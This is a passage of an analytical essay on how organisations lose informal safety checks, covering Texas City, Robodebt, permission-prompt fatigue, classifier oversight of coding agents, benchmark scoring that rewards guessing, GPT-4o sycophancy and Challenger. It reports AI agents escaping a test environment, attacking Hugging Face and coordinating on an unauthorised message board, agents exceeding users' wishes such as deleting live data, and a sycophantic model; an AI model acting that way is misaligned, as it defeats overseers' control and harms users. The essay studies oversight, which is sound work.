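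This last prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because the refinery had recorded 23 deaths in the previous 30 years. If deaths occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one would be about 54% in 12 months and 68% in 18. The true chance would be somewhat lower, because one accident can kill several people. The rising leaks and the February warning are better evidence that the danger was visible in advance, because they pointed to a major process accident and not just another death.

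In the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen beyond the instrument's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and operators had not reported it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, which means coming to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it. An operator seeing the level go off the scale for the first time might have made an informal check by asking why, but after a dozen uneventful startups there seemed to be no reason to. The CSB also found that people feared the consequences of reporting incidents, so fear accounts for at least some of the failure to report.

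The refinery also lost a lot of formal protection, including training and maintenance, and no one can tell from the reports how to separate the effect of unasked questions from that of broken equipment. The reports do show that a safety metric can be accurate and improving while a hazard it doesn't measure gets worse.

### Robodebt and the part of the job nobody listed

Managers at Texas City neglected protections that were still in place, whereas an Australian government department replaced the people who did the checking. From 2015, the department's Robodebt scheme used income data to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how this happened and made 57 recommendations.

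*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces at length the commission's account of the old process. The department already compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person to see whether there was a simple explanation, and if necessary required the employer to provide more detailed payment records. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

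Under Robodebt, the department sent people the income figure from their employer and asked them to go online to explain any mismatch. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging could create a debt where none existed.

Suppose someone earned 1,300 dollars a fortnight for ten fortnights, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year. The system spreads the total of 13,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights, so it counts 500 dollars as earned in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, a rule simplified for this example, the system claims back 200 dollars for each of those fortnights, or 3,200 in total. The person declared everything correctly and owes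 nothing. An officer could have discovered this by asking when the job ended.

Comparing two income figures was the easiest part of the officers' work to specify, and the computer could do it. The conversation that followed was partly formal, because officers had legal powers and procedures, but its value was that people might mention things missing from the data. The department treated this contact mainly as a cost. The expected savings depended on minimising human involvement, and the staff who set up the system deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

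Without automation, the department would have needed more than 40 years to get through the 866,857 possible overpayments it wanted to pursue from three financial years. But the commission thought the 20,000 or so files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money. The department removed the check just as it moved on to the remaining cases, which needed it most because the evidence of overpayment was weaker and an officer's question was more likely to reveal an innocent explanation.

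From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files officers had reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected many automatic debts.

Robodebt only partly fits the description of losing a check "without deciding to", because the department did decide to remove human contact. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not comply with the law. The cabinet proposal then did not mention averaging and contained a false statement that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet therefore approved the scheme from a paper that did not present the loss of a check as a decision to be made.

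Within about four months, newspapers and social media were full of reports of false debts, because the errors were frequent and each had a victim who could complain. The government still defended the scheme, which continued in various forms for years. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), in 2020 the government settled a class action, decided to cancel all debts based on averaging, and apologised. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that by then it had wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people. The minister responsible said that the government had since created thousands of permanent public service jobs.

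The commission's recommendations included genuinely consulting frontline staff while designing a new programme, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness and ease of use. Both would apply equally to a deployer planning to automate a job with AI. An audit can find bad decisions once the system is running. Before then, staff may be able to say which questions they ask that appear in no process chart, though they may leave out habits so familiar that they no longer notice them. Once they stop doing the work, they may also lose the skill.

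### Too little time to ask

An organisation can also keep every job and procedure but lose the time people use to check each other's work. Slack is time, staff or money beyond what routine output needs. A colleague with nothing urgent to do is much easier to interrupt, but slack looks like waste in a budget.

Making colleagues busier can sharply reduce the chance that one is free to answer a question. Suppose an engineer has three colleagues who could answer a question and will ask only someone who is free. If each is busy 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is free is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the company raises their busy time to 95%, the chance falls to 14%. The colleagues do about a fifth more routine work, but the engineer finds someone to ask less than a third as often. In practice, people do interrupt busy colleagues, so the fall may be smaller, but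 deadlines tend to make everyone busy at once, which lowers the chance of finding someone free.

The Texas City refinery had lost slack before its explosion. It had cut its central training department from 28 people to eight. A staffing assessment had recommended an extra control room operator for every startup of the unit that exploded, but managers did not assign one on the day of the explosion. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. In the January 2005 survey, staff complained that the refinery lacked people for anything beyond "normal operating conditions".

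Managers had also chosen to depend more on people. A July 2004 compliance strategy favoured staff and operating controls over new equipment because they needed less capital. It acknowledged that people would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error", and that the refinery would therefore have to invest in them. A few months later, BP's refining leadership asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. The refinery's head objected and got less than half of it reversed. The Baker panel could not determine whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety, but the budget conflicted with the strategy either way.

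There is much less public evidence from AI laboratories. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Both accounts may be right. Automated tests can run in a few days, and a good one may find more problems than weeks of manual work would. But testers with less time will probably run the required tests first, which leaves less time to investigate odd results that those tests were not designed to explain. Neither the report nor OpenAI's reply shows how much of this investigation was lost.

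Reorganisations of safety teams are better documented, but their implications are not obvious. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, as its head of safety systems was leaving. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the chief research officer told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

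In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the technology news site TNW, adding that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the company's head of safety. It is not disputed, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity.

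This arrangement could strengthen some informal checks and weaken others. A biology specialist who sits with the people building a model may hear about an odd result the day it appears, whereas a separate team might get a report weeks later. TNW mentions the risk that a central team becomes a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. But specialists spread across teams may each see a problem that seems minor alone and would look serious alongside the others. They may also find it harder to stop their own colleagues' release.

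The reorganisation alone does not show that OpenAI lost a check. Better evidence would be whether staff still know whom to ask, how often a doubt delays a release, and whether anyone still looks at risks that cross team boundaries. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. So at least one formal check could still delay a model after the reorganisation, though TNW points out that OpenAI hasn't said who decided to slow the work.

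### What past disasters can show about AI developers

Barkett and colleagues try to fit such events into a general account. They identify four mechanisms behind the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters and argue that all four now operate at AI developers:

| Mechanism | In a past disaster | At AI developers, as Barkett and colleagues see it |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Engineers at NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol had to prove the *Challenger* launch unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe | Competition puts the burden of proof on those who want to delay a release |
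| False assurance from past success | Each flight that survived damaged seals made the next easier to approve | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy keep information from those who need it | At Three Mile Island, safety information existed but did not reach people able to act on it | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
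| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the aviation regulator was meant to oversee | Developers define, run and enforce their own evaluations |

The historical half of the argument is stronger than the half about AI, because investigators had access to internal records from all three disasters. For AI developers, the paper relies largely on staff departures, published policies and earlier writing about competitive races. It acknowledges that departures and policy changes might also occur at organisations that are learning under difficult conditions, and that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

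The paper is also inconsistent about its cases. It says that the three disasters share a pattern involving all four mechanisms, but later says that mechanisms which appeared separately in the past now appear together in AI. If all four were present each time, the AI developers resemble the earlier organisations. If one was enough, having all four might make the developers' position worse, but no case in the paper shows what the four do together.

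Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because they are well documented, but three disasters alone can't establish that the four mechanisms make accidents more likely. Suppose 90% of organisations doing dangerous work have the mechanisms, and the mechanisms have no effect on accidents. Three disasters picked at random would then all show the mechanisms 73% of the time (0.9³). If only 20% of organisations had them, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so finding them in all three disasters would be strong evidence of an effect. The paper does not examine organisations that had no disaster, so it can't show how common the mechanisms are.

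The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in every industry it covered, from oil to health care. This suggests the mechanisms are real and widespread. But if they are very widespread, finding them at an AI developer is weaker evidence that the developer is heading for an accident.

The Baker panel found some tolerance of serious departures from safe practice, and apparent complacency about serious risks, at all five of BP's US refineries, but only Texas City had the explosion. Someone studying Texas City alone could easily have blamed the accident on a weakness that all five shared. The panel did find some refineries far better than others, so a closer comparison might have shown which weaknesses mattered.

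Disasters are still useful evidence for narrower claims. A single case can refute a general rule, as Texas City refutes the rule that a falling injury rate means a falling risk of explosion. A well-documented case can also show the order in which events happened and suggest what to measure elsewhere, such as overdue repairs or questions that people have stopped asking.

Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether AI developers are drifting by applying their test to the full history of published safety policies and the accounts of people who left. Recent events at OpenAI show how hard the test could be to apply. In 2026, the company discovered that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Within the same few months, it reorganised its safety work, prepared for a stock market listing and slowed a model. A policy revision at that time would have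 followed both new safety information and commercial pressure. Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by recording the content and stated reason of each revision before they look at what competitors were doing. However, a developer can lose its informal checks without revising its policy.

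## Hesitation before acting

A pause before acting may last only a few seconds. Suppose an engineer at the insurer is about to delete a folder of old test conversations one evening. The folder is bigger than expected, so the engineer leaves it until the morning. Over coffee, a colleague mentions that the release test still reads from it. The engineer never worked out what was wrong with the deletion, but a vague doubt delayed it long enough for someone else to supply the reason.

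The pause saved the folder because the engineer noticed something odd, the delay brought new information, and the engineer acted on it. If each of these steps succeeds half the time, independently of the others, pausing prevents one harmful deletion in eight. An engineer who noticed every odd sign would still prevent only one in four. If the only colleague who knows about the folder is on holiday, even a very hesitant engineer will probably delete it eventually.

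A pause can fail even when people take it seriously. The Nottingham doctor who asked about injecting vincristine into the spine did pause, but the answer added no new information. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, found a similar weakness. Participants checked the agents' work, but they missed hidden defects mostly because none of their checks could have revealed them. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Waiting can also do harm when the damage is already under way, for example when an engineer hesitates to switch off a chatbot that is giving wrong answers.

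### From hesitation to permission prompts

An engineer who hands a job to an AI agent no longer types the commands, so they have no chance to hesitate over an unfamiliar one. Many agents restore a pause by asking for permission before they run a command or change a file. This prompt is a formal check, but it still depends on the person noticing anything unfamiliar and stopping to question it, usually within a few seconds.

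The fullest figures on how people answer these prompts come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. An earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and described the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

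A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who blocks only the dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of prompts, and one who never reads them will approve 100%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It finds the rate suspicious partly because users reject 39% of the plans that the same product sometimes shows them before starting work.

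The contrast suggests that people read plans, but not that they read them for safety. A user may reject a plan because it misses a feature or because they have changed their mind. The rate also varies between products. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a deployment of a system called HULA in which engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated. *Waypoint* also warns that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed a plan.

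Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. Participants considered how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Their scrutiny changed under time pressure. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because someone who keeps approving actions may just be tired.

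Many users have removed the pause themselves. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence than approval rates because it measured how often people stopped something they should have stopped. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

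The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (here, an AI model that judges whether an action is safe enough to run) replaces the person. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier let through. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

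| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, the testers and the classifier together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the testers alone. This estimate is valid only if people would behave the same when working with a classifier. They might read more carefully if it sent them only a few doubtful cases, or less carefully if they trusted it to catch everything.

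Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16. They stopped 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those that it blocked, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance if the sessions were independent. Testers probably did worse on the commands that the classifier missed because some commands were hard for both to recognise.

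Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers with long sessions may have differed from the others in skill or patience.

Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still approved more than 870. They may have already learned in their ordinary work to click through prompts, or they may have been unable to tell from a command what it would do. A rest between sessions would help only a little with either problem.

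### How far the result carries

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no files or customers of their own to lose, so someone looking after a company's live database may well read more carefully. But it probably helped the testers that they knew someone was evaluating them and that the commands were clearly dangerous. Real agents also do things that look harmless but that the user didn't want, and this experiment did not measure whether people catch those.

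Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts. It reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. If the dangerous commands resembled those the classifier was designed to block, the comparison also favoured the classifier. Even a good deal of bias would not eliminate the gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often engineers at any particular company would stop a dangerous command.

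People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and payments. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they were not clicking at random.

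Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the sum of money or the recipient. They saw only 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, so they didn't have time to get very tired. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants soon learned that there was something to look for, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session of ordinary ones. Real work is much closer to the testers' sessions in this respect.

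The excessive actions were also mild, and approving one was not always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People seem to have judged each action by its consequences, which they could picture without technical knowledge.

Another 35 participants wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or have the assistant ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but when the assistant then asked about an excessive action, they still approved it 67% of the time. The rate was 40% among participants who reviewed every action one by one. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Yan assigned some of the rule-writing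 group after the initial random assignment, and that group saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them.

Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose holders had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

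This comparison is observational, because users chose their own mode. The manual group may include more dangerous work, since Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because they run longer, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes.

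Some evidence from inside Anthropic favours people over the classifier. Before the August announcement, Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic had collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so a human pause had stopped at least some of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who stops to read the request has an advantage here, because they know what they meant.

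### Fatigue over months

Habits can also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents wrote for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth.

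Reviewers might have approved more because the agents were writing better code. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they can't rule this out. They favour habituation, partly because approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and partly because comments declined. The decline in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers comment when they find problems. Better code would produce fewer comments even if people read every line as carefully as before.

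A clearer finding is that the typical time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the code was mostly waiting in a queue. The longer delay may therefore have brought no extra scrutiny, but a manager who saw only the delay might conclude that reviewers had become more thorough.

### Asking less often

An agent that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively if the people reviewing its requests tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer whose attention declines as requests accumulate. Its results come from simulations on scored data, not from observing people, but a rough calculation with Anthropic's figures shows how the effect could arise.

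Suppose an agent runs 100 commands in a session and one of them, chosen at random, is dangerous. Assume for simplicity that the user stops a dangerous command 17% of the time during the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that. If the agent asks about every command, the user stops the dangerous one 11% of the time. Suppose instead that the agent asks only about the 20 commands that look riskiest, and that these include the dangerous one 90% of the time. The user then stops it 0.9 × 17%, or 15%, of the time, with a fifth as many prompts to answer. Asking selectively stops the dangerous command more often than asking about everything, as long as the selection includes it at least 65% of the time.

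Even after an improvement from 11% to 15%, most dangerous commands still run. A sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can damage, makes many permission prompts unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code runs in a sandbox, but adds that this is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

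The remaining prompts also need to be easier to understand. The same review found that the most common kind, which shows a raw command on a single line, gives people the least information. Previews of edits and written plans give much more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the reports all involve trouble, they can't show how often careful users avoided it.

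### Scores that reward a guess

An agent that works without asking first has to decide for itself when to pause. Whether it pauses depends partly on how developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because most tests reward guessing. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, "I don't know" earned no credit, the same as a wrong answer.

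If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a model that assigns an answer probability p of being right has an expected score of p for giving it, so guessing is the better choice whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting six right. The model that guesses scores 76 against 70, so a dashboard would rank it higher, even though it gave 24 wrong answers, compared with none for the other.

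Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guessing model in the example falls from 76 to 52, well behind the model that admitted its doubts. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

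The same formula gives the confidence an agent should have before it acts. If a mistake does c times as much harm as a success does good, acting is better than stopping only when the chance of success is above c/(1 + c). For a deletion that would do 99 times as much harm if it went wrong as good if it went right, the threshold is 99%. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring sets c to zero, so a model can't learn from it which mistakes would be worse.

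Some evidence suggests that changing the reward changes the behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, the models were answering questions with known correct answers, and an agent in the middle of a long task may have no single question to decline.

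Kalai and colleagues show that the scoring encourages guessing, but not how much of a model's guessing it causes. They also argue that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from text. The incentive to guess also applies to agents. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, tests whether a model's software repair passes a set of automated checks. If the task is faulty, an agent that reports this and stops gets the same zero as an agent that submits a bad repair.

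### Agents that carry on

A person with an impossible task usually gives up at some point or complains to whoever set it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents often did neither. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its models broke out of a test environment, reports that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved.

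These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had set up. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Nobody has shown that all 198 were impossible, and difficulty alone might lead an agent to look for help. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. The extra time did not have the effect on them that a night's delay had on the insurer's engineer, because nobody who could cancel the task answered them during it.

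Some agents questioned in their written reasoning whether their actions were permitted but carried on, while others refused to take part. Doubt acts as a check only if it stops the work or reaches a person with authority over it. If someone monitors the agents' reasoning, doubts that don't stop the work could still become checks.

How persistent these models are depends partly on their setup. When OpenAI later tested them with the instructions and software that surround its public products, their tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The company has also expanded its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Kalai and colleagues recommended a similar approach for questions. The success of these graders will depend on whether they can tell a broken task from a hard one,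 because otherwise a model could earn the reward by giving up too soon.

Agents sometimes stop to ask questions in ordinary use. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Like a person's hesitation, such a question helps only if the reply is informative and the agent respects it.

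### Was the human pause already empty?

Routine permission prompts gave little protection. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and many users had switched the prompts off. A company that replaces these prompts with a good classifier probably loses little protection against this kind of hazard and may gain a lot. But these results don't show that people have stopped hesitating in general. The prompts replaced an earlier check, engineers' own hesitation before typing a dangerous command, which the experiment didn't test. Nobody knows how often engineers used to stop themselves, so we can't say how much protection was lost when agents took over the typing.

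People still stop and think in a useful way when they are asked rarely, and about something they understand better than the machine does, such as what they meant or whether they want their travel plans made public. They may also do better by watching for trouble than by approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that in Anthropic's February study, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. This depends on someone watching, and according to interviews that *Waypoint* describes, developers rarely monitored agents in real time.

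A plan is easy to reject because the agent hasn't done anything yet. But some of the developers in those interviews treated the plan as a stand-in for the work and assumed that the agent would follow it. A plan can also list every step without showing which ones rest on guesses. The plan for tidying up the insurer's old files would be more useful if it named the folder and stated the assumption that nothing else reads from it. A colleague could then correct the assumption before the agent deleted anything.

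A pause is also more effective if the work stays stopped until someone has a reason to continue. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about the agents and advised that the evaluation need not stop. Under the company's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A tired or uncertain person therefore halts the work by default, whereas a tired person facing a permission prompt tends to click "yes". The rule will stop some harmless runs, and if false alarms become common, responders may learn to dismiss alerts too.

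## Expert doubts that have no number attached

A doubt about a good result can be much vaguer than an alert about an agent, which gives the people on call something definite to investigate. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, "felt" slightly off. They had no measurement to support this, and OpenAI's existing measurements generally looked good. The company released the version and withdrew it within days.

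### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the episode. OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and their weights affect how the model behaves.

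For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and made changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

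OpenAI reviewed its updates in four main ways before releasing them:

| Review | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide; for the most capable models, severe risks such as cyberattacks | Did not block the launch |
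| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these reviews specifically measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing either, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

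The A/B test was probably a weaker check than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research in which convincingly written sycophantic answers sometimes beat correct ones. The insurer made a similar mistake if its release test reused the engineer's test conversations.

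OpenAI chose to rely on the figures over the testers' impressions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In one of the user reports that Georgetown Law collected, ChatGPT had endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

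OpenAI later called the launch a mistake and accepted that the testers had noticed something its metrics did not show. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the decision was harder than it seems in hindsight. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release like this one. Improving scores on good benchmarks is central to AI researchers' work, so they naturally trust a measurement over a gut feeling. Lambert also rejects a suspicion, common among respected people in the field, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose.

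### The promise to act on doubts

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective measures. The company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 doesn't show whether it did, because the slowdown followed a finding that a model's cyber capabilities had reached a formal threshold, so nobody had to trust a tester's impression over a good score.

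A new sycophancy test wouldn't show whether OpenAI has kept its promise about qualitative signals either. It would put a number on one past doubt, but the promise matters most for problems that no test covers yet. Better evidence would be a case in which OpenAI delayed or changed a model because testers were uneasy, despite good scores. OpenAI might have such cases and never mention them, since users don't see unreleased models. A lack of public examples therefore wouldn't show that it had broken its promise.

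### The night before *Challenger*

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), while the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C). On that flight, hot gas had blown past some of the seals and left black deposits behind them. The engineers feared that colder, stiffer rubber would seal the joints too slowly, and they recommended 53°F as the lower limit.

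The engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that someone then asked him to quantify the danger, and that he couldn't. Two of the engineers had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back. Boisjoly could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness" compared with past flights.

Someone on the line then pointed out that gas had also blown past a seal on a launch at 75°F. The objection was reasonable, and Brian Russell, another of the engineers, still accepts that the data was mixed, according to *40 years after Challenger* (The Public's Radio, 2026). But a leak on a warm day shows only that cold isn't the sole cause of leaks. Cold could still make them worse, and the engineers had seen much heavier deposits after the cold launch.

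George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said NASA should not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights had succeeded without one. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

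Lund later explained the change of mind to the Commission. Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove the opposite. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers had good reason to think the risk had risen, but nobody had said how much risk would be enough to stop the launch.

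### How damage became acceptable

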